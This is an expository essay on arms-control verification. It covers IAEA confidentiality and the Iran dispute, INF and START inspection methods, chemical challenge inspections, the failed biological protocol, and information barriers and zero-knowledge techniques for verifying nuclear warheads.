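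The Additional Protocol requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets. The regime must cover the handling of confidential information, the duties in staff contracts, and the response to breaches or alleged breaches. The Board of Governors approves these rules and reviews them periodically. Staff may see safeguards files only if they need them for their work, and their duty of secrecy continues after they leave. The agency can dismiss an inspector who breaks the rules but cannot put anyone on trial, so it depends on national courts for any heavier punishment.

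Governments may give the agency information, as several did about Parchin, and it can then ask the state concerned for an explanation or request a visit. It is supposed to compare each tip with declarations, measurements, satellite pictures and what other governments have told it. For example, the United States gave it documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared the letterheads and signatures with genuine ones and told the Security Council in March 2003 that the documents were not authentic.

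A tip can also make it hard for the accused state to defend itself. From 2005 the agency questioned Iran about documents that seemed to describe work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. In 2008 the agency reported that the governments that had supplied much of this material would not let it give Iran copies. Those governments had sources to protect, but without copies Iran could hardly disprove the documents. The agency's secrecy rules therefore protect informants as well as the host state, sometimes at the host's expense.

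None of these rules prevents the agency from reporting its findings to member governments, which is its job. Its regular reports on Iran have given the amount of enriched uranium, its level of enrichment and the number of centrifuges at each plant. These reports are confidential but seldom stay secret for long. Reuters published extracts from the latest one on 13 November 2026, the same day the agency sent it to member states, in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

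### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing several scientists, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping Israel. They said a critical report by its director general, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel an excuse to attack. They also said the agency had passed confidential information to Israel, including scientists' names, and claimed to have learned this from a large collection of documents that Iranian spies had stolen from Israel.

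Grossi replied that a decision to use force was political and had nothing to do with the agency's report, and that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. His reply answers the accusation about the report fairly well, since Israel did not need the IAEA's permission and had been threatening to attack for years. It doesn't settle whether anyone at the agency leaked the scientists' names, but no public evidence shows that anyone did, and Israel had other ways of finding them. The Security Council itself had published the name of one of the dead scientists, Fereydoun Abbasi, in a 2007 sanctions list.

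Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency. The law took effect on 2 July and required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspection. The agency's remaining inspectors left Iran on 4 July. Some returned in August to watch workers replace fuel at the Bushehr nuclear power station, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. The UN restored its sanctions on Iran later that month. In November, the Board demanded information about the bombed sites and the enriched uranium, and Iran then declared the Cairo agreement over.

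Iran had restricted inspections well before the bombing. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had agreed to apply under the 2015 nuclear deal, and in 2022 it removed many of the agency's cameras. The attacks then left the agency monitoring almost none of the material that mattered most.

### What changed in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that nuclear facilities were among the places hit, but in November The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported that neither country had launched major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. Both accounts could be true if the damage was minor. Either way, Iran could now cite a current war when it refused inspections. In September it told the agency that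 expecting routine inspections under attack was "irrational", as quoted in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

By November Iran had argued, in a statement to member states, that the United States would inevitably learn the results of inspections because it sits on the IAEA's Board, and that nothing guaranteed it would not use them for further attacks. Iran also pointed out that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran is right that the United States would learn the results, and its argument did not depend on finding a spy in the agency.

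Inspectors need to know where a nuclear site is, but that information could also help someone bomb it, as with the uranium-enrichment plant that Iran says it has at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's attack began before they could. The agency told member states in November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that was bombed in 2025.

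In Iraq, Saddam had mainly feared what inspectors would learn about his guards and palaces, which had nothing to do with the agreement. An enrichment plant, by contrast, is what the IAEA is supposed to inspect. Iran could cover unrelated equipment or ask inspectors to keep away from a military office, but it could not let them inspect the plant without revealing its location. Safeguards rules also cannot prevent a government that receives the agency's reports from going to war.

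Western governments do not accept that this justifies keeping inspectors out. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that Iran was "stonewalling" and that, according to Grossi, no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. Grossi has said that Iran is legally obliged to give them access. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. Iran might be refusing because it fears another attack, because it is hiding something, or both.

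As of the Board's meeting in November 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the nuclear facilities bombed in June 2025. Grossi said that in the previous three months they had inspected only Bushehr, which is undamaged. For almost a year and a half the agency has been unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency has not been able to check.

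Iran may also leave the NPT. Its members of parliament were debating this in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said several bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). A state must give three months' notice before leaving the treaty. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so if Iran left, inspectors could lose their right to visit even Bushehr.

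## How did missile, chemical and biological treaties protect what inspectors were not meant to see?

In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited the risk of inspecting each other by specifying what inspectors could measure, where, and with which instruments. Later negotiators took a similar approach to long-range missiles and chemical weapons, and tried but failed to extend it to biological weapons.

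### Why Washington dropped "anytime, anywhere"

American satellites could count silos, but the INF missiles travelled on mobile launchers that crews could move at night and hide. In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which would have opened almost any missile-related site. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the inspectors would study its other weapons.

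As long as Moscow was sure to refuse inspections, Washington did not have to think hard about Soviet officers visiting American sites in return. When Mikhail Gorbachev began to support inspections, American officials worried that they would expose stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Coe and Vaynman report that critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended no inspections at all. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported in March 1987 that Washington had held back its proposals to consider objections from allies such as West Germany, whose bases Soviet officers would visit.

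In August 1987 the United States presented a much smaller verification plan. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, warned that Moscow might use inspections to "acquire a great deal more of our technology" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*). The State Department gave a different reason for the change. Gorbachev had just agreed to abolish the missiles instead of leaving each side 100 warheads, and American spokesmen said a total ban was easier to check. Gottemoeller (2007) agrees in *Looking Back*. Under a limit of 100, an inspector who finds a missile still has to know how many others exist, whereas under a ban a single missile is a violation. Hidden missiles matter more under a total ban, but the easier check partly offsets this.

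An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1988) said the Reagan administration did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had and accepted that Moscow could hide some from inspectors. If so, visits to suspicious sites would have exposed American secrets for little benefit. William Burns, who headed the US arms control agency, told Congress in 1988 that inspections anywhere at any time would put national security at risk "unnecessarily".

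By then Soviet negotiators were sometimes asking for more access than the Americans wanted. Yuli Vorontsov, who led their team, pointed out that the American plan would take inspectors only to the gates of a missile factory, and proposed letting them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but Soviet leaders had also come to believe inspections were less dangerous than their generals claimed. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that visitors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that resistance to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

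### At the factory gates

The August plan had left out permanent inspectors at missile factories because American officials expected the factories to close. But the Soviet Union intended to keep using its plant at Votkinsk. The plant had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile with three warheads, and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with one. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars.

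The final treaty therefore stationed the American inspectors at the plant's exits, day and night. They could patrol the fence but not go inside, as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains. In return, Soviet inspectors could watch a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles.

Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the factory at Magna each week. The Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II, and the Soviet inspectors then used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether its cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. They did not need to know what else the factory made to do this.

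Both countries also restricted what inspectors could see when they were off duty. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse at Votkinsk, described the rules in a 1992 letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Thirty people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day in advance to leave, often did not get permission, and always had an escort when they went out.

Inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. They first measured each large railcar to see whether it could hold an SS-20. If it could, the railcar went through CargoScan, an X-ray system that measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage through the canister. Eight times a year, inspectors could also choose a canister and look inside after Soviet staff opened one end.

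These random openings made it risky to rely on fooling the X-ray. Suppose 40 canisters left the plant in a year and one contained an SS-20. Eight random openings would have a 20% chance of finding it. If four contained SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 61%. (The number of canisters is invented.)

The Soviet Union still worried that CargoScan would record too much, since a full X-ray of an SS-25 could have shown American engineers how its stages fitted together. When the system was ready in February 1990, Soviet officials objected to its tape storage, joint operating procedures and radiation safety. On 1 March they refused to let a railcar be scanned. The railcar stood under constant watch in a building in the American compound until 9 March, when the Soviet staff took it away. They sent out two more railcars without scans that day.

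The American commander, Roy Peterson, had the first canister opened so the inspectors could at least see what was in it. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. They agreed on changes to the X-ray system that met the Soviet concerns without making it less useful, and it was working by the end of March. Soviet officials had accepted the X-ray in principle but kept checking how much it showed, and later complained that some images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

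DTRA, the Pentagon agency responsible for the monitoring, says it ended on schedule on 31 May 2001. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*.

### Counting warheads from outside

The Soviet Union was also converting some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, where the missiles stood in sealed canisters on mobile launchers. CargoScan was at the factory, so inspectors at the bases needed a portable way to tell the two missiles apart. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister, so inspectors could distinguish the missiles by their neutron patterns.

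In the summer of 1989, an American team took reference measurements at two Soviet bases, one with each type of missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, inspectors compared every later reading with these. They accepted a missile as permitted if its reading differed by no more than 50%; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to have opened, regardless of the readings.

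The limit could allow a wide margin for error because three warheads produced far more counts than one. If one produced 100 counts and three produced about 300, inspectors could set the limit at 150. The host watched every measurement and kept the same data, so it knew exactly what the inspectors had learned from the instrument. The data still revealed something about a permitted warhead, which becomes a bigger problem when inspectors measure the warheads themselves.

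### Warheads under covers

START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range missiles and their warheads but did not abolish them, so inspectors had to count them. In 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told the Senate that START would probably need "some form of challenge inspections", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Notes*. Both treaties relied mainly on inspections of declared sites instead.

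A long-range missile can carry several warheads under its nose cone. The treaties limited the number of warheads, but their shape was secret because it can indicate how powerful and accurate they are. Under New START, each country declared how many warheads were on each missile. Inspectors chose one missile at a base, and the host's crew removed its nose cone and covered the warheads. The inspectors then counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declaration. START I was less precise because it assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked only that a missile did not carry more.

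The inspectors could not tell whether a covered object was really a warhead. This hardly mattered for enforcing a limit on warheads, because they counted each covered object as a warhead unless the host showed otherwise. If the host declared an object non-nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector, according to Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the equipment. Sandia Lab News reports that the first detectors of this kind were those used earlier to distinguish the SS-20 missile from the SS-25.

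The host might suspect that a detector secretly recorded more than neutrons, and the inspectors that the host had tampered with the detector. Under START I, the host could examine the detector when the inspectors arrived but could not impair it, and the inspectors could test it again before using it. The US Department of State's *Annex 15 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out both rights.

Covers protect secrets only if both sides can agree on the size of the covers. Two small warheads might fit under one large cover, so the treaties banned covers that kept inspectors from counting warheads accurately. In 2005 the United States complained that some Russian covers, and the way Russian crews placed them, had made it hard to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty allowed.

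New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Covering warheads during inspections could not resolve that complaint. Iran later made a similar one in its dispute with the IAEA. New START expired in February 2026.

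### Inspecting chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extended the problem of protecting secrets to private companies. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary factories. The treaty lists chemicals in three groups, from those with little or no peaceful purpose to those that industry makes in large quantities. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections, about 170 a year, in more than 80 countries, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

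These visits cover declared plants. For other sites, the treaty provides challenge inspections, which take place at short notice when another state suspects a violation. US officials disagreed about these inspections while preparing the government's proposals in 1984. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned sites. The intelligence agencies, the military chiefs and the State Department objected that any country could then enter sensitive American sites just by making a complaint. They also thought the United States should not propose inspections that it could not accept itself.

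The final treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, and the accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable for an undeclared site:

| Time from the inspectors' arrival in the country | What must have happened |
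|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The host knows which site they want to inspect |
| 12 hours after | The host has begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after | The host has accepted the proposed boundary or suggested a larger one |
| 36 hours after | The inspectors have reached the boundary |
| 108 hours after | The inspectors have access inside |

A host can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting anyone in. It has much less time to move large equipment unseen, because once inspectors reach the boundary they can watch the exits and search departing lorries. They can also take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. But they may not search departing people or private cars, so a scientist could take out a laptop or a small flask.

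Once inside, the inspectors negotiate what they can see. The host may cover equipment, remove papers and switch off computers, as under the Additional Protocol. It may also limit sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. Testing a sample from a pesticide factory would then reveal any traces of nerve agent, but not the recipe for the company's new product. The host can also let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they choose at random. If only one of 20 buildings contains weapons, inspectors who enter five have a 25% chance of finding it.

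The chemical treaty also allows the host to take measures to protect national security, a reason the Additional Protocol does not give for managed access. In exchange, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The rules also address inspectors' loyalties by keeping anyone from the accusing or accused state off the team. The accuser may propose an observer, and the host may refuse, but the final report must mention the refusal. Inspectors may not look for unrelated information or keep any they collect.

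No state has tested these rules in a real dispute. In July 2025, OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997, and none had by that October. Governments have preferred specially arranged missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. A challenge inspection is also a public accusation. The accused state can demand one in return, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host hid a violation well.

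Syria would have been an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. It joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but the OPCW could never confirm that its declaration was complete, and found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after joining. Even so, nobody asked for one. The OPCW runs exercises to prepare for a challenge inspection, but 51 of its 193 members had not yet said which airport or border crossing the inspectors should use. The thousands of routine visits are evidence that companies can tolerate inspectors, but not that a suspicious rival would accept what it learned from a partly covered military laboratory.

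### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them, and by spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. Under the draft, countries would declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random, and members could ask for an investigation if they suspected a violation.

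On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes would make it acceptable. Because the talks needed consensus, they collapsed. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

The United States first argued that a visit could prove little. A weapons laboratory might use the same microbes and equipment as a medical one. Counting stocks would not help much, because a small sample can become a large stock within days. Staff can also sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Mahley concluded that the protocol would not catch cheats.

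Inspectors could still learn things they were not meant to know. A drug company may have spent years developing a strain of microbe and finding the conditions in which it grows best, and a competitor could gain from a sample or even a look at the settings. In a biodefence laboratory, inspectors might learn which diseases the United States could not yet detect or treat, and an enemy could then choose one of them as a weapon.

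Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, replied that it protected these secrets. On a random visit, the host would decide how much access to give, and even in an investigation it could use managed access much as in the chemical treaty. Trial visits to company sites had suggested that inspectors could do useful work without taking samples of commercial microbes. Supporters also thought the United States was asking too much of the protocol, since the alternative was no inspections. They argued that inspectors could compare declarations with what they saw and make a large programme harder to disguise, without having to find every hidden laboratory.

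Washington called the protocol both too weak and too intrusive. A visit could be both if evidence of a violation looked like ordinary research and that research was valuable, though some supporters called the two objections contradictory. Their better argument was that visits might deter some cheating even if they could not prove compliance. Nobody could say how much, and visits would deter less if hosts restricted access more tightly to protect their secrets.

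The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the American press revealed that the government had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live microbes. Officials said this was legal defensive research to understand the threat. Inspectors who came across it might have disagreed, and their visit would have shown what the Americans were preparing for. Supporters of the protocol saw secret projects so close to the treaty's limits as a reason for more openness.

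### What made the difference?

The four cases differ in how easily inspectors could recognise a violation and in what else they might see:

| Treaty | What distinguished the banned item | Unrelated secrets nearby | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | A shorter second stage and three warheads instead of one | Many inside the factory, few at its gate | 13 years of monitoring |
| START I and New START | The number of covered objects on a missile | Warhead designs, hidden by the covers | Inspections until 2009 and from 2011 to 2020 |
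| Chemical weapons | Listed chemicals, which a sample can reveal | Company processes, military work | Routine inspections, no challenge inspections |
| Biological weapons | Often only the purpose of the work | Commercial microbes, biodefence research | No inspections |

Vaynman and Volpe's ideas of distinguishability and integration fit the two extremes well, but the INF and chemical treaties show that neither depends entirely on the technology. An SS-20 in its canister looked almost identical to an SS-25, and the two became easy to tell apart only when negotiators chose to measure the second stage and count the warheads. Negotiators also placed inspectors at the gate, where fewer secrets were in view. Chemistry is as common in civilian industry as biology, and a laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a trace because its structure is known. But finding anthrax in a veterinary laboratory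 does not show whether anyone there is making a weapon.

Politics may explain some of the contrast. Gottemoeller notes that the George W. Bush administration generally disliked intrusive verification. In 2002 it signed a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons that had no verification measures of its own, even though missiles are much easier to count than microbes. Another president might have accepted the biological protocol, but the United States had already opposed stronger biological inspections in 1991, the year it agreed to let Soviet officers count the warheads on its missiles.

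## Can an instrument prove compliance and reveal nothing else?

Under START I and New START, a host gained nothing by presenting a dummy warhead, because inspectors counted every covered object against the limit. Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, a host could benefit from giving up dummies and hiding the real weapons, so inspectors would have to confirm that each object was genuine before workers took it apart.

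The best evidence is radiation. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays, and each isotope, or variety, of these metals emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a detector a few metres away can identify the material. But the explosives and metal around it absorb and scatter some of the radiation, and Mayhew and colleagues explain that the resulting pattern can reveal the weapon's internal structure. A rival could use this to judge how good the weapon is, and a state without nuclear weapons could use it to build one. Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear powers to help such a state build nuclear weapons.

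In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its warheads, in what became known as the Black Sea Experiment. The scientists later published simplified models of a warhead. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) describes the publications from that experiment as probably the most precise public information on how a real weapon is built.

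### Attributes and reference objects

One way to limit what inspectors learn is to check only a few agreed properties, called attributes. Suppose the two sides agree that a warhead must contain at least 2 kg of plutonium. The inspectors learn that an object passes, but not whether it contains 2.1 kg or 5 kg. Engineers can also test the instrument on unclassified plutonium samples.

The host knows the threshold too, so it could remove 2 kg from a warhead that contained 4.5 kg, and the remaining 2.5 kg would still pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host always knows exactly which tricks will escape detection. A threshold closer to the true mass would catch more of these tricks but reveal more about the warhead's design.

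The alternative is to compare each object with a trusted reference, or template. Inspectors could get the reference by taking a warhead from a randomly chosen missile on an active base, since a state is unlikely to keep dummies on the missiles it relies on. A warhead with plutonium missing would then fail to match. The neutron checks that distinguished Soviet SS-25s from SS-20s were a crude version of this. A comparison good enough to catch a careful fake needs a much more detailed measurement, which would be secret. And if the host managed to replace the reference with a fake, identical fakes would all pass.

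### The information barrier

An information barrier can protect either kind of measurement. The host puts the closed container next to detectors inside a shielded enclosure. Electronics in the enclosure analyse the radiation and compare the result with the agreed threshold or reference. Only the answer leaves the enclosure, as a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a design in which the operator can reach the display, controls and power supply, but every part that might hold secret data stays inside. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a design that adds a one-way link to the display, such as an optical fibre, and a "security watchdog" that reacts if someone opens the enclosure.

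The host must be sure that the box contains no hidden transmitter or memory from which the inspectors could recover the measurements. The inspectors must be sure that it contains no hidden switch that turns the light green for a dummy. Specialists call the first check certification and the second authentication. The box will probably stay with the host between inspections, which gives the host a chance to alter it. The inspectors cannot take it home to examine afterwards, because it may still hold secrets.

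Modern electronics make both checks harder. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a chip may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show. Neither side can look at every component to make sure the other has not added something.

### What governments built

The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to build such a system between 1996 and 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia had proposed. The plan was for the IAEA to monitor surplus plutonium and uranium from the two countries' weapons programmes, so that the material could not go back into bombs. Some of it still had secret shapes or compositions.

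The experts agreed on three questions, which Mayhew (2021) sets out in *Verification Is Possible*: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set mass of it. Measuring gamma rays would answer the first two, and measuring neutrons would answer the third. An object could pass all three tests without being a warhead, but the project needed only to confirm that the material was what the owner said it was. The project ended before the experts had developed a method for uranium.

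American engineers demonstrated an early version at Los Alamos in June 1999. According to *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, it analysed the neutrons on a desktop computer running Windows and standard IAEA software. This was convenient for a demonstration, but neither side could have checked all the software. The later design, AVNG, was a large box with red and green lights that would shut down if anyone opened it.

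The hardest question was who should supply the box. If the IAEA did, Russia or the United States would examine it with undisclosed methods and might reject it without giving a reason or even returning it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure they had not altered it. The three agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the United States and Russia ended the project before they could do so. They had also not settled the cost, unofficially estimated at $10 million a year, or what would count as putting material permanently beyond military use. Russian and American laboratories kept working on the prototype, and by 2010 their demonstrations had satisfied Russian security officials, though the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it.

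Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries had to develop the instrument without sharing secret information about warheads. They built a portable, battery-powered information barrier from standard commercial parts. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold, because weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that they tested it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, in Scotland. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples of known composition. Norwegian researchers later tried the method on spent reactor fuel (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, 2021).

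The testers knew what each sample was in the laboratory, but by 2015 the two countries were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field. Suppose an instrument is right 95% of the time and a host presents 900 real warheads and 100 fakes. The light will turn red for about 95 of the fakes and 45 of the real warheads, so about a third of the red lights will be false alarms. The inspectors cannot tell which ones are false from the measurements, because the barrier hides the data. They can only test the object again or ask for other evidence.

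Inspectors also need to know about the building and containers around the instrument. In December 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which stood in for a nuclear state's weapons laboratory. The hosts would not give them building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would work, how the host might fool the detector or where someone might divert material. Norway and Britain concluded that hosts and inspectors should agree on detailed procedures well before the first visit.

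### A measurement that records no secret

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, proposed a method in which the instrument never records the secret data. An information barrier, by contrast, collects the data and then hides it. The three researchers borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

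Their 2012 paper illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a secret number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob counts the same total in both, he can be fairly confident that the bags matched. But he does not know how many marbles came from the bags, because he never saw how many were already in the buckets.

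The 2012 version needed a detector that did not exist. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, the three replaced it with bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. The tubes have no electronics, and the bubbles stay in place, so the host can add some in advance. Nature published the protocol in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An inspection would go like this:

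1. Inspectors choose a reference warhead from a deployed weapon. The host seals it and the warheads for dismantlement in containers, and both sides keep track of them on the way to the test site.
2. The two sides agree on a total, such as 1,000 bubbles. This is what a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
3. The inspectors announce which way the containers should face and where the detectors should go.
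4. The host knows the warhead's design, so it can work out how many bubbles each detector will gain behind a real one. In private, it adds the rest and covers the tubes.
5. The host offers two sets of preloaded detectors. The inspectors decide which set to use with the reference and which with the object they are testing.
6. Both objects receive the same dose of neutrons, and then everyone counts the bubbles.

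Suppose the reference warhead would add 380 bubbles to one detector. The host secretly preloads 620, so a matching object brings the total to 1,000. The inspectors knew that number beforehand, so they learn nothing about the warhead. If a substitute blocks more neutrons and adds only 300, the total is 920.

Bubble counts vary randomly, so a detector that should show 1,000 bubbles will typically be off by about 32, the square root of 1,000. With a genuine warhead, the count would be off by 80 or more about once in 90 measurements, so a single reading of 920 is suspicious but not conclusive. If ten detectors each fell about 80 short, the total would be about 9,200 instead of 10,000. The typical random error in that total is only 100, so chance could hardly explain a shortfall of 800.

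Glaser and his co-authors simulated a fake test object with lead rings in place of tungsten ones. They set the test so that it wrongly rejected 5% of genuine objects. With 60 to 65 detectors, it missed fewer than 1% of the fakes.

The host has to make the preload random too. If it put exactly 620 bubbles in the detector every time, all the variation would come from the warhead's 380, and the totals would typically differ from 1,000 by about 19 instead of 32. After enough measurements, the inspectors could square that difference to learn that the warhead had added about 380. If the preload also varies randomly around 620, the totals vary exactly as a random count averaging 1,000 would.

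The inspectors' choice in step 5 stops the host from matching a false preload to a fake. A dishonest host could prepare one set with 620 bubbles for the reference and another with 700 for the substitute, so that both totals would come to 1,000. But if the inspectors swap the sets, the substitute shows 920 and the reference 1,080. If the inspectors always notice a mismatch, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round and about a 3% chance over five rounds. Preloading 700 in both sets would not help, because the reference would then always show 1,080.

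The protection works only for a host that follows the rules, because when an object does not match, the counts reveal something about how it differs. This gives the host another reason not to cheat, but genuine warheads may also differ slightly because of how they were made. Glaser and his co-authors suggest shuffling the detectors before the count, so that inspectors might notice a small difference but would not know where in the warhead it was.

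### Does it work in the laboratory?

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, carried out the first experiment with this method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was a pattern of five-centimetre aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. They fired neutrons through it at a row of seven preloaded bubble detectors. Bubbles hid one another in the photographs used for counting, so the team kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles and added up ten exposures, for an expected total of 1,191. They then tested an identical object and four fakes:

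| Object under the hood | Chance that an identical object would differ this much |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The last fake would fail a test that rejected results below 5% but pass one that rejected only results below 1%. More measurements would make the difference clearer. The team used no nuclear material and tested the objects from only one direction with neutrons of one energy.

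They also calculated the odds of cheating undetected with more objects. If a host presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, and a fake tested with the wrong preload has a 10% chance of passing, the host would escape detection 19% of the time. Two independent rounds would reduce that to under 4%.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hid the information with a metal foil instead. In one version, they send X-rays through the object, and each isotope absorbs X-rays of particular energies. The remaining beam hits a foil that contains the same isotopes, in amounts known only to the host. The foil absorbs and re-emits X-rays at those energies, and a detector counts them. The count depends on both the object and the foil, so the inspectors cannot work out what is in the object. They can still compare the object with the reference, because the foil is the same for both.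 *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, 2017) reported that the method could distinguish stand-ins for real and fake warheads in a realistic amount of time. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that a similar method with neutrons could detect differences in materials and shape.

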